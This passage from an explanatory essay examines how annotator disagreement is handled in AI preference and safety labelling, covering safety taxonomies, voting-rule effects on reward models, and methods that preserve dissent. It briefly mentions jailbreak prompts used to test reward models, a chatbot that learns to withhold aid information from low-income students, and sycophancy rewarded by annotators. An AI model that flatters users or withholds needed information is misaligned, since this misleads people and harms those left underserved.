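For some of these risks, annotators can check a response against established facts. In one example from the annotation standard, the request is to build a perpetual motion machine, and the preferred response explains that this is physically impossible. No comparable facts can establish whether pointed criticism of a government policy harms the national image. If the guidelines treat such criticism as a risk, annotators must reject it even when they consider it fair and useful, and their agreement will look the same as it does for perpetual motion.

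GB/T 45654 also requires developers to test their models on questions that the models should answer, including ones about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a chatbot can't satisfy the standard by refusing every sensitive question. The list includes discrimination based on belief but doesn't settle whether the mild religious joke counts, so whoever writes the detailed annotation rules has to decide.

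The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group that published an English translation of GB/T 45654, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition between Chinese AI companies.

### Whose disputes do other rulebooks settle?

American companies and international groups also write taxonomies that decide contested questions. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe a Meta model that classifies users' messages and chatbots' responses as safe or unsafe. They found no single standard for categories of unsafe content, so they created a "sample taxonomy" of six. Meta's in-house red team, which probes models for harmful behaviour, used it to label 13,997 prompts and responses. Their account of the labelling includes no agreement score.

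When a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, one of Meta's rules counts any response that doesn't link to appropriate health resources as inappropriate, even if it is entirely supportive. The rule is cautious and easy for annotators to check. But the psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study who looked for empathy might well prefer a warm reply with no links over a list of phone numbers. Under Meta's rule, that psychiatrist would have to mark the warm reply as unsafe.

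The way Meta trained Llama Guard shows how directly a label depends on the rulebook. The model takes a list of categories of unsafe content as input along with each conversation. For some training examples, Inan and colleagues removed the category that a conversation violated and changed its label from "unsafe" to "safe". The conversation stayed the same, and each label was correct under the categories supplied with it. They designed the model this way so that other developers could substitute their own categories.

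*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety benchmark that covers 12 hazards, from violent crime and hate to defamation and unqualified financial advice. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops benchmarks for the AI industry, ran the project with the AI Verify Foundation. The working group was open to anyone and made its design decisions by consensus, but most members were researchers and engineers. Contributors included employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA. AI models judge the responses, and people rate a small percentage of them to check the models' accuracy.

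AILuminate applies the same policy to every locale. The first version covers American English, with French, Chinese and Hindi planned. A single policy makes scores easier to compare across languages, but it means the working group decides for both France and India whether a response about religion counts as hateful. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that later versions will need to address regional requirements and cultural differences. Meta later based new versions of Llama Guard on the MLCommons categories, so the group's decisions can affect tools outside its own benchmark.

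The table compares these rulebooks with the two from China:

| Rulebook | Who wrote it | Agreement or other check | A dispute that it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BeaverTails*, 14 harms | Researchers, mainly at Peking University | 81.68% between annotators on safety labels | Strong political opinions are unsafe |
| *Llama Guard*, 6 categories | Meta | No agreement score in the account of labelling | Replies to users who intend self-harm must link to health resources |
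| *AILuminate*, 12 hazards | An open working group, mostly researchers and engineers | People rate a small share of responses to check the AI evaluators | One policy applies in every locale |
| GB/T 45654, 31 risks | State bodies, universities and companies | GB/T 45674 requires reviewers' approval but no coefficient | Harming the national image is a safety risk |

Researchers and companies in China wrote their own rules and also contributed to the state's. The organisations that drafted GB/T 45654 include Peking University, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and an institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

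The lists from both countries overlap a good deal. All four cover discrimination and help with crime, and both AILuminate and the Chinese standard treat intellectual property infringement as a risk. The clearest difference is that the Chinese standard protects the state's political system and image, while Llama Guard and AILuminate have no category for this. The rulebooks also differ in authority. The Chinese government uses GB/T 45654 to support the registration and testing of public AI services, whereas a developer can replace Meta's taxonomy with another. Agreement scores don't show these differences, because trained annotators could apply any of the lists consistently.

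Annotators can also disagree because they learned different rulebooks. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safety filters to new policies, notes that BeaverTails labels may flip under another set of rules. BeaverTails annotators judge the question and answer together, so a harmful question followed by a refusal can be labeled safe. Many other datasets and policies also consider the intent of the question. Careful annotators trained on different approaches would often disagree without either making a mistake. Some of the flips have other causes, such as borderline cases and automated judges that react to keywords.

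### The case for writing the rules down

A developer can't avoid taking a position on the joke, because the chatbot has to respond somehow when a user asks for one. People who make the same request can reasonably expect similar treatment. Without a rule, the chatbot's behaviour depends on which annotators happened to label similar pairs, and on details of the wording that nobody intended to matter. A consistent policy also lets the developer test whether the finished model behaves as intended.

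Röttger and colleagues add that a written rule is visible, so people can review and challenge it. That is very hard to do with a preference spread across thousands of individual labels. Someone who objects to the BeaverTails rule on demonstrations can point to the exact line. If the same preference had come from a majority vote among annotators, a critic might never have noticed it.

This is a good argument for prescriptive annotation, but it only works if the developer publishes the rules that annotators actually use. Röttger and colleagues give Facebook's content guidelines as an example of a detailed policy, a 300-page document that a whistleblower shared in 2021. A short list of categories isn't enough, because the contested decisions are often in the examples and exceptions. People also need to be able to criticise the rules safely, and the people who write them need some reason to respond.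 China's standards are public, but the state that approved them also restricts political criticism. Meta has no obligation to change its rules, even though its critics can speak freely.

An audit also requires a record of which rule produced which label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't keep one, and proposes storing the relevant guidelines with every label. Suppose two annotators reject the joke, one because it discriminates by belief and the other because it contains crude language. Their labels match, but only the second should change if the developer relaxes the rule on crude language. With the reasons on record, the developer could find the affected items without relabelling the whole dataset.

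Even detailed guidelines leave gaps that annotators have to fill with their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend diverse annotators even when everyone is supposed to apply the same rule. They also warn that whoever chooses the rule may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing it.

### Giving the public a say

Some developers have asked the public to help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The experiment built on a method in which an AI annotator uses a list of written principles, called a constitution, to pick the better of two responses. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's suggestions through Polis, an online platform that identifies groups of people who vote alike. They submitted more than 1,100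 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

The organisers built a constitution from statements that had broad support across the groups, and Anthropic trained a model on it. About half of the constitution's ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. In tests, the model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's constitution and showed less social bias.

Selecting principles by broad support leaves out contested questions, just as dropping the items that annotators disagree about does. If one group wants chatbots to joke about religion and another objects, neither group's principle gets into the constitution. The AI annotator must then decide from more general principles, such as being respectful, and its training will probably determine what "respectful" means. As a result, the public mostly influences questions on which people already agree, and the developer still decides the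 questions that most need a rule.

In 2025, as part of what it calls collective alignment, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank responses to prompts on contentious subjects and explain their choices. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some of the changes their answers suggested and decided against others.

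Both projects used descriptive annotation to help write prescriptive rules. This gives people a chance to argue against a rule before annotators have to apply it, which an agreement test can't give them. But a thousand participants are too few to represent every group that uses a chatbot, and the companies still chose which questions to ask, how to combine the answers and which results to adopt.

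## What can be done instead of applying one threshold?

An agreement threshold removes a much larger share of contested items than of settled ones. Suppose a developer shows each preference pair to three randomly chosen annotators and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. The developer would keep 86% of the pairs on which opinion splits 95 to 5 (0.95³ + 0.05³), but only 37% of those on which it splits 70 to 30. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds, the share of 70–30 pairs would fall from 50% to 30%.

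The labels that remain also misrepresent opinion. When three annotators all agree about a 70–30 pair, they take the majority view 93% of the time (0.343 / 0.370). A reward model trained on these labels would learn that 93% of people prefer the refusal to the mild joke about religion, and the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores would grow from 0.85 to 2.54 points. A majority vote of three annotators keeps every pair but still raises the apparent share from 70% to 78%.

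### Pooled preferences work like an election

Keeping every label doesn't make training neutral. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any response any score, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

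Suppose 70% of annotators rank a refusal first, the mild joke second and a crude joke last. The other 30% rank the mild joke first, the crude joke second and the refusal last. The refusal beats each joke 70% of the time, so its count is 70%. The mild joke beats the refusal 30% of the time and the crude joke every time, so its count is the average of the two, 65%.

The developer now samples a second crude joke, which everyone ranks next to the first. The refusal's count stays at 70%, but the mild joke's rises to 77%, the average of 30%, 100% and 100%. The reward model therefore gives the mild joke the highest score, although nobody's preferences have changed.

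Annotators can change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 70% falsely reported that the mild joke was worse than the crude ones, its count would fall to 30% and the refusal would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts are known to give voters a reason to do this. An agreement test wouldn't detect the false reports, because the 70% would still agree with each other.

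Comparisons also record only which response people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot helps school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to provide less of it. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 points. A response that includes it adds 3.2 points per user on average but loses the comparison 80 to 20.

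Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value of responses from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That may be roughly true of random mistakes, but it is false in the Pell Grant example. Average value isn't necessarily the better standard, because it gives extra weight to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous.

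### Acceptable answers that lose

A forced choice also does not show whether the annotator would have accepted the losing response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to questions about local life, such as religion, work and language. Three participants saw each of the 107 prompts with three responses, and they could accept as many responses as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more participants. A developer who kept only one winner for each of these prompts would discard at least one other response that most participants had accepted.

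Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Both dates are defensible, depending on which event the question is about. Some well-informed people would therefore fail a gold item that accepts only "1957".

However, the high acceptance rate alone could explain why 79% of prompts had two or more responses with majority support. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more with majority support. The 79% figure therefore doesn't show that participants had good reasons for accepting the responses.

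Annotators' written reasons are better evidence than an agreement score. In one example from Chua and colleagues, a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice. Two also accepted a response about language and identity because it explained the tension between national identity and the habits of private companies. The paper presents a few such cases as illustrations, which don't establish how common the pattern is.

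Choosing a single winner can also exaggerate the winner's support. The response in position A won on 57 prompts and the one in position C on 14, though majorities accepted A on 79 prompts and C on 73. On 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for the most support, so some of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties.

A developer could ask annotators whether each response is acceptable before asking which is better. This adds little work, because annotators have to read both anyway. The extra question separates pairs with one bad response from pairs with two good ones, which look identical when labeled only "chosen" and "rejected".

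### Training on the disagreement

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train on the share of annotators who chose each response, known as a soft label. For the 70–30 joke pair, the penalty becomes:

−0.7 × log(p) − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the reward model gives to the refusal. The penalty is lowest when p is 0.7. If the developer trains on the majority vote instead, the penalty is −log(p), which keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a paper on labelling hate speech, cites a survey that found soft labels generally improve calibration, meaning a model's probabilities better match actual frequencies.

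A soft label shows that 30% of annotators chose the joke, but not who they were or whether they meant to choose it. Training on soft labels also doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise new response pairs that people disagree on. Zhang and colleagues' reward models failed to do this even after training on every annotator's label.

Developers can keep more information by training a model to predict each annotator's label separately. Gordon and colleagues introduced one such method, jury learning, in 2022. The developer chooses how much weight each demographic group gets, as if choosing the make-up of a jury.

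The composition of the jury can determine the result. Suppose 60% of an annotator pool is religious, and 90% of the religious annotators and 40% of the others prefer the refusal. The refusal then has 70% support in the whole pool and 65% in a jury split evenly between the two groups. In a jury with one religious member in ten, it has only 45% support, so that jury would choose the joke. Developers also choose a composition when they recruit annotators, but with jury learning they have to state it.

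A person's demographic background may not predict their labels well. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that annotators' individual behaviour or moral values predict their safety labels better than demographics do. It adds that this information is costly to collect, and that demographics can still be a useful substitute. *PluriHarms* (2026) mentions another option, an annotator embedding, which is a list of numbers that the model learns for each person. An embedding can capture habits that no questionnaire covered, but the model needs a fair number of labels from each person to learn it.

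### Reward models that predict a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a method that works even when the developer hasn't recorded who gave each label. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, to represent how much people's valuations differ. In one version, it gives each response an average μ and a spread σ, and calculates:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

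Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If A's average is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.5, people prefer A about 92% of the time. If A's spread is 2, because some people love it and others hate it, the figure drops to 69%. A single pair can't show whether a close vote came from similar averages or a wide spread. The model has to learn this from many comparisons, in which a divisive response sometimes loses even to mediocre ones, while a response that everyone likes rarely does.

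The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's 2022 preference data, where annotators had judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They mixed the two halves without telling the reward model which was which. They then gave each reward model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful, and counted how often it scored the harmful response above the safe one:

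| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by the low end of their predicted range (the score that only 1% of the predicted scores fall below), not from predicting the range alone. A response that is helpful but harmful has a high average score but a very low score at that point, so it ranks below a safe response.

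Ranking by the low end settles disagreements in favour of whatever people object to least, which isn't always desirable. In the Pell Grant example, the worst outcome is a loss of 1 point if the information is included and 0 if it is left out, so this rule would leave it out even with everyone's true values as input. A developer still has to decide when a strong objection should count for more than a strong need.

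The disagreement in the experiment also came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different values. A developer who had recorded which instructions were used for each label could have trained two models, one for each set, and combined them deliberately.

### Does keeping disagreement make a better model?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, varied both the annotators and the treatment of disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses.

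The paper describes men as rating the responses 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If half of women chose a given level of toxicity or higher, about 45% of men would. Black participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did. Country made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

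The researchers then trained seven small language models on ratings from different groups. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to favour preferred responses without training a separate reward model. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on ratings from liberals instead of conservatives raised emotional awareness scores by 0.049, and training on ratings from White participants instead of Black participants raised them by 0.046.

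These figures don't show that one group gives better feedback, because GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and its scores may reflect some groups' idea of emotional awareness more than others'. The researchers checked its scores against those of two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but that doesn't rule out a bias that the experts share.

The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect. The table shows how much training reduced toxicity compared with the original models:

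| How the researchers treated the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | 0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Kept one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only responses with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that consensus filtering weakens alignment. The unanimity result is hard to interpret, though, because a smaller dataset could explain much of the difference. People gave different ratings to about 85% of responses, so the filter left roughly 260 responses to train on, compared with 5,475 ratings when the researchers kept everything.

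Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per response, so they make a fairer comparison. Averaging did clearly better, but it also hides disagreement, so it more likely won because majority voting suits a five-point scale badly. When three people give three different ratings, there is no majority, and the researchers chose among the ratings at random, which would explain why majority voting barely beat using one person's rating. The experiment is good evidence against unanimity filters on small datasets and against majority votes on long scales. It is weaker evidence that models learn from the disagreement itself, and a lower toxicity score doesn't show that a model serves minorities better.

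### Which tests could replace the threshold?

Before annotators start, a developer can sort items by what would settle a disagreement about them. The Canberra pair belongs with the factual items and the joke pair with the contested ones. The developer shouldn't sort by how much annotators agree, because that would classify shared errors as settled facts and careless disagreements as differences in values. Some items, such as the date of Malaysia's independence, need a clearer question before the developer can sort them.

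For factual items, the developer can require a minimum accuracy on gold items and have experts check a random sample of labels, including labels annotators agree on. For contested items, the aim is to estimate reliably how opinion splits. If 70% of the pool prefers the refusal, a panel of 81 people will usually come within 10 percentage points of that share. Two such panels should come within about 14 points of each other 95% of the time, so a developer could keep a 70–30 pair if two panels' results are this close.

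The table lists further tests and what each one misses:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Show annotators some pairs twice | Choices that an annotator makes at random | Mistakes that an annotator makes every time |
| Plant errors in good responses | Errors that many annotators overlook | Kinds of error the developer didn't think of |
| Compare agreement within and between groups | Opinions that follow people's backgrounds | Differences that the recorded backgrounds don't capture |
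| Have a second panel label the same items | Results that depend on who happened to be on the panel | Views that are missing from the whole pool |

**Repeated items.** A developer could show each annotator ten pairs again after a few weeks, in reverse order, and require the same choice on at least eight. Someone who repeats 90% of their choices would pass 93% of the time, while someone who guesses would pass only 5% of the time. But an annotator who repeats 68% of their choices, the average in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, would fail two times out of three. A developer who fires everyone who fails could lose much of an ordinary workforce, so it may be wiser to use the result to weight each person's labels.

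Ghafouri and colleagues suggest different responses to different kinds of inconsistency. They would exclude or give less weight to ratings that don't reflect a preference, and redesign questions that people misunderstand. They would use methods that represent several views only for preferences that remain stable. They also found that demographics, politics and personality explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so developers have to measure it because they can't screen for it when they recruit.

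**Planted errors.** Ordinary attention checks are too easy to reveal shared errors. Ali and colleagues told participants to select "Neutral" or "Strongly Agree" on certain questions, which catches people who aren't reading but not people who believe a false claim because it is stated confidently. A developer could instead change one fact in a correct, well-written answer, such as replacing Canberra with Sydney as Australia's capital, and see whether annotators prefer it to a plainer correct answer.

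This test can also show whether annotators' mistakes are independent. If each annotator independently misses 20% of planted errors, any two will both miss about 4% of the errors. If 18% of the errors are missed by both, the two are mostly missing the same ones, and a majority vote won't help much. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than the errors a capable model makes, so the developer should treat the result as a best case.

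**Agreement within and between groups.** The GRASP framework compares how much people agree with members of their own group and with members of other groups. In the example where 90% of religious annotators and 40% of the others prefer the refusal, two religious annotators agree 82% of the time, two non-religious annotators 52%, and one from each group 42%. Overall agreement is 58%. It would also be 58% if everyone preferred the refusal but clicked the wrong button 30% of the time, but then agreement within each group and between the groups would be 58% as well.

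Ali and colleagues report agreement within groups but not between them. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among men and among women, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups, so people in each group disagreed a lot among themselves. Without the agreement between groups, a reader can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences between groups. A developer who compares dozens of groups should also expect some differences by chance, and should confirm any differences on new data.

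### What should a developer report?

A useful report of agreement would name the annotator pool, give a confidence interval for each score and include the individual labels. Jha argues that an AI judge's agreement with humans is hard to interpret without knowing which humans provided the labels. He could compare experts with crowdworkers only because MultiPref includes every annotator's label. He couldn't repeat the comparison on HelpSteer2, which was released without annotators' identities, or on PRISM, which has only one participant per conversation.

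Developers should also report how they handled ties. Across all of MultiPref, the share of pairs on which experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how Jha turned split votes into a single label. If developers published the individual labels, readers could apply their own rule.

### How many annotators should judge each item?

A developer with a budget for 1,000 labels could collect one label on each of 1,000 items or ten labels on each of 100. Research seems to support both approaches. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons between two models more reproducible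 on the same budget.

The best split depends on what the developer wants to measure. If the aim is an average score over N items with K annotators each, the variance of that average is:

variance between items / N + variance between annotators / (N × K)

For a fixed number of labels, the average is most precise when every label goes to a new item. Its variance is the variance between items divided by the number of items, plus the variance between annotators judging the same item divided by the total number of labels. Only the first term depends on how many labels each item gets. Suppose the variance is 1 between items and 2 between annotators. With 1,000 labels, the variance of the average is 0.003 for one label per item and 0.012 for ten, so using ten labels per item doubles the standard error. This assumes that different annotators judge each item. If the same few people label everything,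 their habits don't average out.

Learning how people divide on each item requires more than one label per item. If 70% of people prefer one response in a pair, the share measured with three annotators can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and its standard error is 26 percentage points. The standard error falls to 14 points with ten annotators and to about 5 with 100.

According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology supports this distinction. The researchers built a simulator from five real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. They generated ratings for two models, one worse than the other by a controlled amount, and tested thousands of ways to divide a budget.

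Scoring models against the majority vote worked best with many items and a few annotators per item. Measuring how closely a model matched the full distribution of human answers worked better with fewer items and many more annotators per item. For example, if 70% of people prefer the refusal and a model predicts 90%, the model has the majority right but overestimates its share by 20 percentage points.

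The study found that capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten annotators per item, whereas benchmarks typically use three to five. About 1,000 labels were often enough if the researchers divided them well. However, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for differences in how individual annotators behave made differences between models less statistically certain, and significant results required larger budgets. That analysis needs an identifier to link each person's labels, and public benchmarks often leave this identifier out.

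All of these studies concern evaluation. For training data, collecting one label on each of many pairs can still make sense, as OpenAI did with its summaries, provided that researchers also use a smaller sample to measure how people disagree.

### Cost and privacy

The cost of these tests varies a lot. Suppose a developer has 50 annotators and 10,000 pairs, each with a single label. Showing every annotator ten pairs again adds 500 labels. Planting 100 errors and showing each to five people adds another 500. Together, these two tests increase the number of labels by 10%. Measuring opinion on 50 contested pairs with 81 people each adds about 4,000 more, and the developer has to recruit people beyond the original 50.

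Ghafouri and colleagues accept that testing everything would be expensive and suggest repeating a small subset of items. They leave open how little testing is enough to improve the data, so a developer can't yet be sure the extra spending will pay for itself.

Privacy is a harder problem, because labels on contested items can reveal an annotator's religion or politics. People in small groups are easy to identify. Some age groups in Chua and colleagues' study contained only one person, and Ali and colleagues had six American Indian or Alaska Native participants out of 1,095. Publishing such people's individual labels next to their backgrounds could expose them even without their names.

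A developer can reduce the privacy risk by giving each annotator a random identifier and storing backgrounds separately. The identifier is enough to compare an annotator's answers on repeated items and to train annotator embeddings. Comparing groups requires backgrounds, but the developer can do this privately and publish only totals for groups above a minimum size. Annotators should also be free to withhold their background, as participants in Ali and colleagues' study were, though the comparisons will then miss some people.

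### Does keeping dissent protect careless or mistaken people?

Methods that preserve every annotator's view can also preserve mistakes. If 30% of annotators believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, a soft label trains the reward model to treat the wrong answer as having 30% support. Consistency tests won't remove these annotators, because they sincerely believe the answer and will give it each time. The developer needs a reference answer for factual items, and so has to separate them from contested ones first.

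For contested items, a stable minority view should remain in the data, but the developer doesn't have to act on it. Some people may consistently want a chatbot to insult a religious group. Knowing that 5% of a pool holds this view is useful, for example when choosing a jury, and the developer can still prohibit such insults with a written rule.

Developers also have to watch for annotators who abuse the process. Once annotators know that dissenting labels won't be rejected, some may click at random, and others may exaggerate their views to influence the model. Repeating items can catch random clicking but probably not exaggeration.

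### The chatbot still has to give one answer

A chatbot has to respond to each user, however well its developer measures disagreement. Ali and colleagues mention three approaches from earlier work. A chatbot can adapt to a chosen perspective, match the spread of answers in a population, or offer several reasonable responses at once.

One reply can give both dates for Malaysia's independence and explain them. The joke is harder, since a chatbot can't both tell it and refuse. If it matched the population, it would refuse 70% of the time and joke 30% of the time, so two people with the same request could get different treatment by chance. Adapting to the user avoids this, but it requires knowing what the user wants, and it could encourage the kind of flattery that annotators already reward. Most developers will need a default for users who haven't stated a preference.

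In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argue that when people's feedback conflicts, developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences into decisions. Chua and colleagues cite the paper for the view that combining preferences is a normative choice, not a neutral technical step. On this view, developers who train on pooled comparisons have already adopted a voting rule, so they should choose one deliberately.

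In the example with one refusal, one mild joke and two crude ones, the winner depends on the rule. A rule based on majority wins selects the refusal, which beats every joke 70 to 30 in direct comparisons. The Borda count selects the mild joke. So does a rule that tries to avoid giving any group its last choice, because the 30% rank the refusal last and the 70% rank the mild joke second. If people vote for every response they find acceptable, the result depends on how many of the 70% accept the mild joke. If 45 of every 70 do, it wins with 75% support against 70% for the refusal.

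A developer can use social choice theory to learn what each rule does, but not to find a rule that is right for every purpose. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that people's views of other options shouldn't affect how the group ranks the refusal against the mild joke. The Borda count violates this condition, as the example with the second crude joke showed.

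Voting rules also take the voters, the options and the preferences as given. A rule can't correct for an annotator pool that leaves out the people most affected, or create a preference where an annotator has none. In the Pell Grant example there are only two options, and 80% of users would rather not see the information. Any rule that treats users and options equally and selects the option with more votes will leave the information out. A developer who wants low-income students to see it has to decide that their need outweighs the majority's mild annoyance, or have the chatbot ask students whether they need help paying for college.
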